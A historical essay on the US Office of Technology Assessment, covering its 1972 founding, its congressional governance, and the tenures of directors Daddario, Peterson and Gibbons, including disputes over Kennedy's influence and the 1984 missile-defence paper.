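# The directors of the US Office of Technology Assessment, from Daddario to Herdman

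## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and what could its director decide?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the United States Congress that analysed the likely effects of technologies for the committees that draft federal law. Congress created it by an act of October 1972 and closed it in September 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office and chose its director. The four directors were Emilio Daddario, Russell Peterson, John Gibbons and Roger Herdman.

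The office was small. Congress capped its staff at 130 in 1978 and at 143 from 1985, and its yearly budget peaked at $21.3 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The office produced about 750 publications in roughly two decades. The most substantial were its assessments, full studies of a technology that set out policy options for Congress and their consequences without recommending any.

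Under the 1972 act, the office was to alert Congress to a technology's effects, good or bad, before they became pressing. It was also to give Congress technical advice from outside the executive branch, which employed most of the federal government's scientists.

These purposes require different kinds of office. An office meant to give early warning has to pick its own subjects, because committee chairmen seldom request studies of problems that nobody has noticed yet. If it is meant to give independent advice, it has to answer committees' requests, on their subjects and in time for their bills. With a staff of 130, OTA had less time for one purpose when it worked on the other. The historian Gregory Kunkle argues that the wish for independent advice was the main reason OTA was created, and that it then crowded out early warning. His article, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), was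 written as Republican leaders were moving to abolish the office and is the fullest account of the founding debates.

### Daddario's bill, 1963–1970

In the early 1960s federal spending on research was growing fast, and members of the House Committee on Science and Astronautics felt unable to judge the programmes they had to vote on, including the moon landing. Their chairman, George Miller of California, said they had to take "a great deal on faith". In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska pointed out that the expert witnesses before a committee were often the scientists who had conceived the programme and would spend the money. Bartlett's bill to create a congressional science office died in committee.

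Miller's committee set up a subcommittee on science, research and development that year and put Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, in charge. At its first hearings Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, told Daddario that the executive branch's work had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with it. A 1964 staff study found no agreement on what to do about this. It recommended making more use of the national academies and hiring technically trained committee staff, but did not propose a new agency.

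Early warning was much more Daddario's own idea. Kunkle traces it to his worry about the side effects of progress, especially pollution, but adds that Daddario did not oppose technology. In October 1966 the subcommittee published the first report to use the term "technology assessment", according to *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (Hahn and Chalk, 1972), a history written for Congress two months after the act. The report's examples included toxic pesticides, radioactive waste, technological unemployment and computer data banks, and it concluded that Congress needed an "early warning" system. In March 1967 Daddario introduced a bill to start discussion of such a system. That summer he defined technology assessment as policy research that gives "a balanced appraisal to the policymaker" by identifying the issue, working out the effects of alternative courses of action and presenting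 the findings.

Daddario then spent two years finding out whether anyone could do this. Three studies appeared in 1969. The Legislative Reference Service, the forerunner of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), reviewed 14 cases in which Congress had had to gather technical information. The National Academy of Engineering ran three trial assessments, and the National Academy of Sciences studied the principles of assessment and where in government the function might be placed. In April 1970 Daddario introduced a bill for an Office of Technology Assessment.

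By then, critics in industry took the idea for regulation in disguise and called it "technology arrestment". Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to trace the effects of a technology, even a past one, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Daddario replied that the committee had no plan to "regulate every gadget that comes down". In Kunkle's reading, such attacks led Daddario and his allies to argue for the office less as a way to steer technology and more as a source of the information that Congress needed to remain, in Daddario's words, "an equal branch in our Federal structure".

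The committee approved a revised bill unanimously in September 1970, but an attempt to bring it to the House floor failed on a point of order. Daddario left the House to run for governor of Connecticut and lost. John Davis, a Georgia Democrat, took over the subcommittee and the bill.

### The Brooks amendment

Davis's bill, which reached the House floor on 8 February 1972, provided for a Board of 11: two senators, two representatives, four members of the public appointed by the president, the director of OTA, the director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and the Comptroller General, who headed the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency. The committee wanted the public members because few members of Congress were scientists. Earlier drafts had given outsiders a larger share of the seats. By CRS's count, they held all five in the 1967 bill, and seven of 13 and then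 six of 14 in the bills of 1970.

Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted differently. The president would appoint the four public members and already appointed the Comptroller General, and a presidential appointee picked the director of CRS. Those six would outvote the four members of Congress and choose the director of OTA, which Brooks said gave the president a "7 to 4" advantage. His count was a little strained, since the Comptroller General and the director of CRS both run agencies that work for Congress. Without those two, the president's nominees would only match the members of Congress, four to four. But Brooks's fear of presidential control was common in the House that year. His amendment created a Board of ten members of Congress, five from each house, with three of each five from the majority party. It also took away the director's power to start assessments, hold hearings, issue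 subpoenas and report findings.

Members adopted the amendment, which settled who would govern the office, by 29 votes to 19. The House then passed the bill by 256 to 118. Democrats favoured it by 180 to 39, while Republicans split 76 to 79. Kunkle believes that the bill would have failed without the promise of advice that Congress could use against the executive. That is plausible, but the evidence is speeches, and the House never voted on the bill as Davis had introduced it.

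Several Republican objections had little to do with the president. H. R. Gross of Iowa called the office "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office could not hire the few people needed. Charles Mosher of Ohio, the senior Republican on Daddario's old subcommittee, answered that the General Accounting Office reviewed decisions after they were made and that CRS did not do studies of this kind. Lester Jayson, the head of the Legislative Reference Service, had told the subcommittee that he thought his service could do the work more cheaply than a separate agency, but that it had never had to defend a controversial study in public.

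In the Senate, the debate turned to the balance of parties on the Board and the standing of the director. Brooks wanted the majority party to control the Board. Mosher wanted equal numbers, to avoid what he called "a Joint Committee type of operation". Davis and two Democratic senators, Edward Kennedy and Warren Magnuson, wanted a director of some prestige who could start assessments. Brooks replied that Congress could not let any staff member do so. The final text gave the parties equal numbers, restored a limited right for the director to start assessments, and moved the outside experts to a separate Advisory Council. Brooks lost on majority rule but won the larger point, that only members of Congress could vote on the Board. Kunkle credits these compromises to the conference that reconciled the two houses' bills. Hahn and Chalk, writing much closer to the event, report that the conferees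 accepted the Senate's version with only minor and technical changes, so the Senate committee probably deserves the credit. President Nixon signed the act on 13 October 1972.

### What the act left to the director

Under *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972), the Board set the office's policies and the director carried them out. The Board appointed the director for six years and could remove him sooner, and the act listed no required grounds for removal. The director sat on the Board as a thirteenth member without a vote. The other twelve were three senators and three representatives from each party. The chairmanship alternated between the two houses with each new Congress, every two years, so a director who served a full term would answer to at least three chairmanships. The Board could report a recommendation only if a majority of its members agreed, so neither party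 could approve one alone.

A request for an assessment could come from:

- the chairman of any committee of Congress, acting for himself, for the committee's senior minority member or for a majority of its members;
- the Board;
- the director, "in consultation with the Board".

An ordinary senator or representative could not order a study, and a minority member had to go through the committee chairman. Since chairmen come from the majority party, and the Democrats held both houses throughout the 1970s, the committee requests of OTA's first years came through Democrats. The Board also had to authorise each assessment and its funding, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1994). A director who wanted to give early warning of something could propose a study, but had to persuade a Board of politicians to spend money on it that committee chairmen wanted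 for their own subjects.

The director had more freedom in running the office. He hired the staff and set their pay, within the Board's policies, and could appoint a deputy with the Board's approval. The office could sign contracts with outside researchers, and executive agencies had to give it information on request. It could not run laboratories, and only the Board could issue subpoenas. Finished assessments went to the committee that had requested them. The office could also publish them, unless security law forbade it or the Board chose to withhold them under the exemptions in the freedom of information law. The director depended on yearly appropriations from Congress, so members who did not sit on the Board could cut the office's funding regardless of the Board's view.

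The Advisory Council had twelve members: the Comptroller General, the director of CRS and ten members of the public, eminent in science, engineering or related work, whom the Board appointed for four years. It could review the office's activities and findings and make recommendations to the Board, but under the act it did so "upon request by the Board". It could not start or stop an assessment. Daddario's 1967 bill would have made outsiders of this sort the entire governing board.

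### The directors

The Board first met on 10 April 1973, seven months before it had any money, and the office began work in January 1974, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The Board had chosen Daddario as director in November 1973, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978) mentions no rival. Daniel De Simone was his deputy. Under the act the deputy took over whenever the directorship fell vacant, and De Simone did so twice, after Daddario and after Peterson. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1979* (1980) dates the second vacancy from Peterson's resignation in March to Gibbons's arrival in June. Gibbons was the only director to complete a six-year term, and he served more than two. He left after President-elect Clinton nominated him as science adviser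 on 24 December 1992, as AIP's *OTA Director Nominated to be Clinton's Science Advisor* (1993) reported.

The start of Herdman's term is harder to date. According to the office's annual report for fiscal 1993, new senior managers began moving into place in late January 1993, and a new director was confirmed by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The report does not give the date of the confirmation or mention an acting director, though Herdman may well have served as one for part of those eight months.

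| Director | In post | Previous career | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emilio Daddario | November 1973 to 1977 | Democratic congressman from Connecticut | Announced his resignation on 18 May 1977, saying that he had always planned to go once the office's first phase was over |
| Daniel De Simone (acting) | 1977 to January 1978 | Deputy director of OTA | Peterson took office |
| Russell Peterson | 16 January 1978 to March 1979 | Research director at the chemical company Du Pont; Republican governor of Delaware; chairman of the federal Council on Environmental Quality; president of the organisation New Directions | Resigned; went on to head the National Audubon Society, a conservation group |
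| Daniel De Simone (acting) | March to June 1979 | Deputy director of OTA | Gibbons took office |
| John Gibbons | June 1979 to January 1993 | Physicist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory; head of an energy and environment centre at the University of Tennessee | Became President Clinton's science adviser |
| Roger Herdman | 1993 (confirmed by 30 September) to the closure in September 1995 | Vice president of the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center | Congress stopped funding the office |

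## Why was the office in trouble under Daddario and Peterson?

Daddario ran the office largely to suit the Board and the committee chairmen. By 1977 this had displaced most of its early-warning work and opened it to accusations that it served one senator, Edward Kennedy. Peterson ended the Board members' control over hiring and tried to choose more of the subjects the office studied himself. He resigned after about fourteen months.

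### Daddario and the committees

Kennedy, the Board's first chairman, also chaired a Senate subcommittee on health and scientific research, where drug manufacturers and administration experts had contradicted each other about generic drugs. He proposed that OTA's first study help resolve the argument. The Board had planned to hear the Advisory Council's opinion before approving any study, but the Council would not meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, called the delay "ridiculous". According to Kunkle, Daddario agreed that they need not wait, and the Board went ahead without the Council.

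Harold Brown, the president of the California Institute of Technology and the Council's first chairman, later listed the study among the office's good and useful work. But it set an awkward precedent, because a chairman had put OTA to work on a dispute in his own subcommittee before the outside experts could comment. Council members had already learned that they would have little say. When they began suggesting subjects at their first joint meeting with the Board, Charles Mosher, the vice chairman, warned them that Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign that the office was making policy. The office surveyed committee staffs for subjects instead.

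Requests came in quickly. The annual report for 1975 by the Office of Technology Assessment (1976) counts 73 in two years, 38 of them in 1975. Many concerned a current programme or a local interest. Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia asked about federal aid to energy and coal research in Appalachia and his own state. Two representatives wanted OTA to hire a contractor to audit the safety of Washington's transit system. A few concerned the longer term, such as one for a study of the future role of the car. Not every request was necessarily approved, but together they show what the committees thought the office was for.

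Committees often liked the studies they received. When the Senate debated whether the government should drill for oil offshore, senators on both sides cited OTA's report. But Brown objected to the choice of studies. In a letter of 10 December 1975 to Olin Teague, the Texas Democrat who had followed Kennedy as chairman, he urged the Board to turn down more requests. Many were for reviews of existing programmes, literature searches or economic studies, most of which CRS, the General Accounting Office or the new Congressional Budget Office could do with far greater resources. Council members often had very little time to comment on a study before the Board approved it. Brown wanted more long-term work, because the Council had always thought that the office should provide "an early warning system".

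He also suggested that OTA needed staff who could carry out substantial studies themselves, and "the appointment procedures necessary to produce such a result". The phrase about appointment procedures looks like a polite reference to OTA's hiring, which became a public scandal eighteen months later.

Teague replied that he agreed with most of this but would not go far towards a larger staff. Supporters had assured Congress that OTA would be a small office that contracted out its studies, and he believed that it "would be unfunded today without those assurances". He asked the Council to identify long-range studies whose value Congress might not yet see, but did not promise to refuse any committee's requests. The committees had welcomed most of the office's work, and Teague knew of no better way to judge it.

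Brown gave up the Council's chairmanship in 1975, after two years, but stayed on the Council until January 1977, when he left to become President Carter's secretary of defence. Kunkle describes this simply as a resignation in 1975 and attributes it to the Council's weakness. Brown's letter is plainly frustrated, but he also blamed the members, and himself most of all, for giving the Council too little time. A House commission was harsher in 1976, finding that OTA fell "substantially short" of expectations, partly because of inexperience, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office written about ten years after it closed.

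### Kennedy's influence

The office was accused of belonging to Kennedy before it had produced any studies. The *Wall Street Journal* published Jude Wanniski's article "Teddy Kennedy's 'Shadow Government'" on 27 March 1973, two weeks before the Board first met. Martin's *Interviewer’s Briefing Materials* gives the date in a reading list for two interviews with Ellis Mottur, Kennedy's science adviser and later an assistant director of OTA.

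In the Miller Center's *Interview 1 with Ellis Mottur* (2009), recorded in 2006 for an oral history of Kennedy's career, Mottur described how OTA got its first money. Elford Cederberg of Michigan, the senior Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, refused to pay for a Kennedy "shadow government". Mottur learned that Dow Chemical was the largest employer in Cederberg's district and told a Dow executive, Levi Leathers, that a place on the Advisory Council was possible and that support from Cederberg would help. Dow's chairman spoke to Cederberg, who wrote to Kennedy recommending Leathers and offering to back the appropriation. Leathers joined the Council. Mottur believed that OTA would never have opened otherwise. That may be too strong, but The New Atlantis also concludes that the office would not have received its first funds without Kennedy.

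Once the office had money, several Board members placed their own people on its staff, as the political scientist Bruce Bimber found in a 1996 book quoted in The New Atlantis. Mottur was the most conspicuous case. He said his title was assistant director but he "still was working directly for Kennedy", and never for Daddario. He continued to write Kennedy's speeches. Within OTA he looked after the Board, chaired the group that planned new assessments and ran a programme on research policy that reported to the Advisory Council instead of to the director. Mottur said Daddario knew he had to get Kennedy's approval for things.

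Daddario disliked interference from the Board members' aides. In the Miller Center's *Interview 2 with Ellis Mottur* (2009), Mottur recalled that before the Board's first public meeting, Daddario had the chairs behind the members removed so that their aides could not sit there. Mottur, an aide to Kennedy, spent the meeting kneeling behind Kennedy's chair.

Kennedy became chairman again in 1977. On 18 May Daddario announced his resignation, and newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced him out to make Mottur director. William Safire, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, attacked the supposed plan on 26 May under the headline "The Charles River Gang Returns". He called OTA a "happy hunting ground for Kennedy apparatchiks" and predicted a flow of reports proving Kennedy right on everything from medical research to mass transit.

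Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican and the Board's vice chairman, resigned from the Board effective 1 July. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critique published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that she complained that Kennedy dominated the office. She is probably also the unnamed Republican who, according to a history in The New Atlantis, left because Kennedy had made OTA a "one-man operation". A prominent Democrat on the Board complained too, accusing Kennedy of using the office for "personal political purposes", according to the same history.

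Senator Richard Schweiker, a Pennsylvania Republican, left the Board on 14 June. The Office of Technology Assessment's annual report for 1977 records his resignation without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether he too was protesting. His seat went to Orrin Hatch of Utah, who later became Peterson's chief opponent.

Kennedy denied that he was trying to monopolise the office. Daddario denied that anyone had pushed him out, and nearly thirty years later still did not recall Kennedy "stifling or interfering" with its work. Mottur blamed Holt, who he said was thinking of running for the Senate and started the rumour for publicity. He said he then published a letter withdrawing himself from consideration. Mottur was devoted to Kennedy and offered no evidence about Holt's motives, so that claim deserves little weight. I give much more weight to his description of his own job because it supports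 Kennedy's critics by showing that a senior official of a supposedly neutral office was working for the chairman of its Board.

The evidence that Kennedy controlled what OTA studied is weaker. Apart from the generic-drug study, the best evidence is the list of requests for 1975, when Teague was chairman. Only one of the Senate committee requests came from Kennedy, jointly with the Republican Jacob Javits, though it covered several health topics. Seven came through Warren Magnuson's Commerce Committee. The list would not include anything Mottur arranged informally, and no comparable list is available for the years when Kennedy was chairman.

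As for slanted findings, neither Mottur's critics nor his own account mentions a report that Kennedy altered, and Safire's warning was about future reports. OTA also disagreed with the Democratic leadership while Kennedy was chairman. In August 1977, it published an analysis of President Carter's energy plan that agreed with him about the seriousness of the energy crisis, but concluded that supplies of every fuel would probably fall short of the plan's targets and called one of its conservation goals "overly optimistic".

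Some critics on the left called the office a rubber stamp for the White House and said it lacked the courage to investigate controversial matters, according to Warner, who cites the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of February 1978. The energy analysis is evidence against the charge that it was a rubber stamp. The charge that it avoided controversy is more plausible, since an office that takes most of its subjects from committee chairmen is unlikely to study what they would prefer to leave alone.

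It is still unclear whether Kennedy wanted Daddario gone or meant Mottur to replace him. Kennedy could not have appointed Mottur with Democratic votes alone, because Republicans held half the seats on the Board and at least one Democrat was already complaining. But the suspicion was reasonable, because members of the Board had put their own aides on the staff and Daddario had not stopped them. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell who controlled the office.

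### A year without a permanent director

In August and October 1977 De Simone, as acting director, had to defend the office at its first oversight hearings. The House Science and Technology Committee held three sets that year, through the subcommittee that Daddario had once chaired. The questions included how much early warning OTA was really doing and whether it dwelt too much on the harm that technologies cause.

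The new limit of 130 staff also forced cuts, and by the end of the year OTA had let most of the surplus employees go. De Simone admitted that this had hurt morale and efficiency. The staff had spent much of the year scattered across nine sites on Capitol Hill and didn't begin moving into one building until December. To keep up its output, the office would have to rely more on consultants and contractors, which was nearly the opposite of what Brown had recommended two years earlier. It already used about 450 consultants and 230 contractors.

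In July 1977 the Board sided with Brown on one matter, reserving about 25 percent of the money for assessments for longer-term studies of issues that did not yet concern Congress but probably would. The Board did this three months before it offered Peterson the job, although he sometimes gets the credit for turning OTA back towards early warning.

The search for a director produced more than 200 nominations, but Mottur, Kennedy's aide, recalled that none of the good candidates wanted the job. The newspapers were attacking Kennedy daily, and Mottur decided that only a well-known Republican would stop them. By his account, he found Peterson, who also held a doctorate in chemistry, on a list of former Republican senators and governors. Peterson was expected to free the office from Kennedy's influence. The Board offered him the post on 27 October and he accepted on 18 November.

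### Peterson's bid for autonomy

Peterson told The New Atlantis that before he accepted the job, the heads of the National Academy of Sciences, the National Academy of Engineering and the Institute of Medicine advised him to refuse it unless he could hire and fire. The act already gave the director that power, but Daddario had not been able to use it freely. Mottur said that Kennedy offered Peterson much more independence than Daddario had enjoyed. But Peterson recalled that two powerful senators on the Board, one from each party, objected when he stopped members from placing their aides at the office, and one threatened to halve the budget. Peterson answered that he would rather have "half the budget and a credible organization".

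Both versions may be partly true, and in both the result was a staff that answered to the director. Mottur left some months after Peterson arrived. Senators of both parties resisted, which also suggests that patronage was a habit of the Board, with Kennedy the best-known example.

Peterson then turned to the choice of subjects. Until 1978 nearly all requests had come from committees and a few from Board members, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Priorities 1979* (1979). The director had hardly used his right to propose studies. Peterson set out to use it systematically:

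- Between February and May 1978 the office asked more than 5,000 people which technological issues mattered most to the United States and the world. About 1,000 of them had advised OTA before.
- They sent in 1,530 suggestions, and the staff took another 2,875 from published literature.
- The staff combined and ranked these, asking among other things whether a study would provide foresight, whether Congress was interested and whether OTA could do it.
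- The Advisory Council spent nearly all its effort for nine months proposing, criticising and ranking subjects. The office also consulted every Board member and the staffs of almost all committees.

The result was a list of 30 subjects, published in March 1979. The national water supply came first and the world's food supply second. Further down were "Peace Technology" (eighth), the effects of microprocessors on society (ninth), weather and climate technology (14th) and electric vehicles (23rd). The Board had already approved seven subjects from the exercise in 1978, including the effects of nuclear war, applied genetics and the cost-effectiveness of medical technologies.

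This was much closer to the early warning Daddario had first proposed than anything OTA had done under him. It also gave the Council something to do. Peterson said its members were "really ecstatic" about the list.

Hatch, a devout Mormon, objected to the subject of the fourth item, "Technology and World Population", although its description recommended no policy. The study would have covered rapid population growth and what governments might do about it. It would also have compared the safety and effectiveness of contraceptives and examined whether economic development or contraceptive services did more to lower birth rates. Peterson said Hatch "went off the deep end" and accused him of ethical lapses and extravagance, charges that The New Atlantis calls spurious. Peterson said he resigned to "remove this source of antagonism". He was also leaving for the Audubon post, which he had long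 wanted.

Others who worked with Peterson remembered a wider problem. Mottur claimed that Peterson had alienated the whole Board and Council and many committee chairmen. This is hard to reconcile with the Council's months of work on the list, and Mottur was hardly neutral, since Peterson had ended arrangements like his. Peterson's deputy, a better witness, shared his concern for the environment but thought him so committed that "advocacy overwhelms objective analysis", and unwilling to accept opposition from anyone. If the deputy was right, Peterson had made the office independent of the Board's aides but had not made it look neutral.

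The office and Congress also had a simpler conflict over time and money. Warner notes that members of Congress complained of too many short studies under Daddario, then of too many long-range studies and too little attention to committees under Peterson. The Board had accepted long-range work in principle when it created the reserve, and Peterson reported unanimous support for his way of setting priorities at a joint meeting of the Board and Council. But the office was so small that his studies could easily delay the ones chairmen were waiting for. Kunkle blames Peterson's fall on this search for autonomy and says that it nearly ended OTA.

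Peterson probably resigned when he did because Hatch was angry, and he had so little protection from that anger because the office had lost goodwill among committees. Peterson served slightly longer than Kunkle's "scarcely a year," but he still completed less than a quarter of his six-year term.

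## How did Gibbons win a reputation for neutrality, and how well did it hold?

Gibbons persuaded most members of both parties who dealt with OTA that it was neutral. He answered committees' requests, had people with opposing interests criticise each study, and kept his own opinions out of the reports. Some conservatives remained unconvinced, and a 1984 paper on missile defence seriously strained OTA's reputation for neutrality.

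### Repairs in 1979

At Gibbons's swearing-in, John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat on the Board, told him he was "the last chance OTA has to survive". Gibbons recalled the warning 27 years later in the Miller Center's *John Gibbons and Lionel Johns Oral History* (2006). George Brown, a California Democrat who later chaired the Board, told much the same story in 1998, according to Physics Today's *In Retirement, Jack Gibbons Returns to His Roots*.

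Gibbons had served on panels for the office's early studies and had run an energy conservation office under President Nixon. Lionel Johns, one of his assistant directors, told the Miller Center that he and Gibbons were both "closet" Republicans, though neither had been politically active. That background made it harder to describe Gibbons as Kennedy's man, even though Kennedy telephoned to tell him he had the job.

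Gibbons faced a budget crisis soon after he started. Ted Stevens of Alaska, the Board's Republican vice chairman, wrote in the office's annual report for 1979 that the crisis and other internal problems had threatened its ability to serve Congress. Stevens gave no figures. The likely cause was overspending on individual studies, which Kunkle credits Gibbons with ending. The office also had a backlog of old assessments, which left little room for new ones.

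On 12 September 1979 the Board passed a resolution on the director's responsibilities. According to Warner, it let the director spend up to $30,000 without the Board's approval to look into an issue or a possible study. Stevens described wider changes to the Board's procedures that year. They made it easier for Gibbons to develop proposals, answer short-term requests and deliver finished work promptly, and they gave the Board more of the information it needed to oversee him. The Board had thus agreed to give Gibbons a little of the freedom that Peterson had tried to take.

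Gibbons mainly served the committees. Peterson had drawn up his priorities list with the help of thousands of outsiders, but Gibbons began surveying the committees each year about what they needed. He also introduced the "technical memorandum", a short publication drawn from an unfinished assessment, so that Congress could have the relevant part before it voted.

Gibbons kept control over hiring, Peterson's main gain, as Burnham reported in *Little-Known Agency Draws Worldwide Interest* (1984). But OTA's early-warning work suffered again. Frank Press, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Burnham that OTA had become "too popular with Congress" to spend enough time on large questions about the future.

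### From request to release

A typical assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000. Warner counted 15 stages. These are the ones that mattered most for neutrality, as he and the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* describe them:

1. A committee chairman requested the study, usually together with the committee's senior minority member. OTA's staff had often suggested the subject, and a Senate aide complained to Warner that they were continually "lobbying" for requests. The staff then checked that interest was broad and bipartisan.
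2. The Board decided whether to go ahead. It asked, among other things, whether the issue was of national importance and whether OTA could add something that others could not. Board meetings averaged less than an hour, because OTA's staff had usually settled any disagreements with the members' aides beforehand.
3. The project team worked with an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including experts and representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times. OTA did not ask its members to agree, so no interest could hold up a report by refusing to compromise.
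4. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders commented on the draft, among them government agencies and groups with a stake in the result. The team decided which criticisms to accept.
5. The final draft went to Gibbons with a memo that listed the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's answers to them. If he approved the report, he sent both documents to the Board, whose members could see which objections the team had rejected and why.
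6. The Board took about two weeks to authorise release. The requesting committee then received the report, every member of Congress received a summary, and OTA published it.

The panel was the most visible of these safeguards, and it could backfire. Gibbons told the Miller Center about a congressman who called a report on coal "terribly biased" because a member of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had sat on its panel. Gibbons pointed out that the National Coal Association had been on the panel too, but the congressman still took the presence of an opponent as proof of bias. No panel could have satisfied both him and the Sierra Club. Johns thought a report was about right when each side felt it slightly favoured the other.

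Gibbons wanted OTA's reports to be "policy relevant, but never policy prescriptive", according to *John H. (Jack) Gibbons*, a memorial by Baldwin, Bierbaum and colleagues, who knew his work. George Brown thought this was a weakness as well as a strength, and argued in the 1980s that Congress needed clearer advice.

The office was less strict about neutrality than its reputation suggested. In September 1992 Gibbons authorised an internal review, which OTA published as *Policy Analysis at OTA* in 1993, after he had left. Five staff members examined 18 reports, two from each of OTA's programmes, and found explicit or implicit recommendations in seven. Many colleagues believed that the 1972 act prohibited recommendations, but the reviewers found no such rule in the act or in any policy of the Board or the director.

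They also found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports, one of which was so one-sided that it could look like advocacy. Eight reports contained little or no analysis of the options they offered. The teams' options most often came from brainstorming or from the project director "sitting and thinking". Programme managers had chosen the sample and OTA's own staff judged it, so the true record was probably no better.

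None of the congressional staff or outside experts whom the reviewers consulted accused OTA of favouring a party. One expert complained that its options usually involved more federal action, and the reviewers confirmed that only a few of the 18 reports considered less. They thought this was partly justified because OTA worked for the federal legislature, but warned that readers could take it for ideological bias. A Republican who wanted a smaller government could therefore distrust the reports without believing that OTA favoured the Democrats.

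### The Carter paper, 1984

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would end the threat from nuclear missiles. The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". OTA expected a committee to ask about it, and hired Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study whether beam weapons in space could destroy Soviet missiles just after launch. When Carter was about half finished, two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Republican Larry Pressler of South Dakota and Democrat Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts, asked OTA to publish his findings before a hearing.

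The request was bipartisan, but the study did not need the Board's approval. Background papers could be released without it, and the $29,700 cost was $300 below the limit on what Gibbons could spend at his own discretion. The resolution that helped him answer Congress quickly also let him publish on one of the most partisan technical questions of the decade without a Board vote. OTA customarily gave Board members at least three days to see such a paper before release. It sent them this one on 23 April 1984, and Pressler released it the next day.

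On 22 March, when the Board ordered a full assessment of missile defence, Stevens had worried that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect for the public to expect or the government to base policy on. Carter treated less ambitious defences separately and noted that some experts saw strategic value in them. He also took sole responsibility for any errors. But at the hearing on 25 April, Gibbons read large parts of the paper aloud and appeared to agree with it, although OTA rarely cited background papers in testimony. Many people then took Carter's conclusion for OTA's official view, and Gibbons was partly to blame.

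On 4 June William Taft, the deputy secretary of defence, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon said it contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons asked three outsiders to read it alongside the Pentagon's criticisms: Charles Townes of the University of California at Berkeley, the retired air force general Glenn Kent, and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. All three praised the paper and advised him by telephone not to withdraw it, and he did not.

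Warner's critique for the Heritage Foundation, dated 7 November 1984, is the fullest statement of the case against OTA. The foundation was hardly neutral itself, having published a paper that year in favour of space weapons. Warner objected that:

- Carter had links with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned against SDI, and OTA should not have hired him;
- the paper contained serious technical errors, according to SDI's own study team, the Los Alamos laboratory and three prominent scientists;
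- OTA might have published secrets, because an army official had warned that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices and OTA had not asked those offices to clear it;
- Gibbons's three reviewers were all unsympathetic to strategic defence.

Warner's case for the last charge is weak, since he offered evidence only about Townes. He could have made a better argument from the introduction to Carter's paper, where Carter thanks Kent among those who helped with the research. At least one of the "independent" reviewers was therefore judging work to which he had contributed. Warner also presented Carter's conclusion as applying to any "successful" defence, when Carter had meant a perfect or near-perfect one.

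On security, Carter wrote that he had used classified information but could give an adequate picture without it, because the physics was well known. The FBI told Orrin Hatch, who had been on the Board for seven years, that it could not investigate without a request from the Board or an executive agency. Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the charges. Kunkle writes that they "did not hold up", but cites only the minutes of a Board meeting, and the Board had its own reasons for wanting the matter to end.

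The complaint about management is much harder to dismiss, because OTA's own Advisory Council shared it. The Council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the study and instructed him not to publish anything similarly flawed. He promised the Board a "careful retrospective view", and OTA and the Pentagon began drafting a standard procedure for clearing sensitive material. Even Warner thought OTA's quality controls were on the whole as careful as those of the other congressional agencies, but he wanted the Board to approve every publication and to cut the director's limit to $20,000.

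Kunkle says that OTA largely avoided contentious issues after this. But in 1988, after studying SDI for almost two years, it concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used against a Soviet attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*. By then Peter Sharfman, who had supervised Carter's paper, was saying that SDI's managers would accept its main findings. Stevens still thought that OTA had wasted its time as "the focal point for a lot of dissidents". Both men spoke to Reppert (1988) for *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*. According to the article's headline, the office had won over most sceptics.

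### Why did most of both parties trust the office?

The best outside evidence is a 1991 project by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, which is not conservative. *The Political Economy of Expertise*, in Cato Unbound, quotes the project's finding that OTA was "considered highly credible by members of both parties". Mervis's *OTA's Gibbons* reports that a Carnegie Corporation commission praised the office's "solid reputation" at about the same time. Congress also increased OTA's budget from $12.1 million in fiscal 1982 to about $21 million by 1991, and Republicans controlled the Senate for much of that time.

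Most of the other praise came from people who used OTA's work or had a stake in it. Gibbons himself told Reppert that the office enjoyed "a lot of support from the conservatives". The congressional staff whom OTA's reviewers interviewed had all used its reports. Their opinions are good evidence that OTA treated its users fairly, but little evidence of what members who never read its reports thought. *Technology Assessment in the USA*, a later scholarly article, says that some Republicans frequently accused the office of being a tool of the Democratic Party, but it does not say when.

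Gibbons's conduct is the usual explanation for the trust. He never used any of more than 500 reports to promote his own views, according to the American Institute of Physics' *President Clinton Picks John Gibbons as Science Adviser to Reinvent Policy* (1993). After the leaders of both sides in a House debate quoted the same OTA report, he asked Dingell, a Board member, what good that had done. Dingell told him that he had "raised the level of the debate", which was his job. The main exception is his testimony on the Carter paper, which caused the worst dispute of his directorship.

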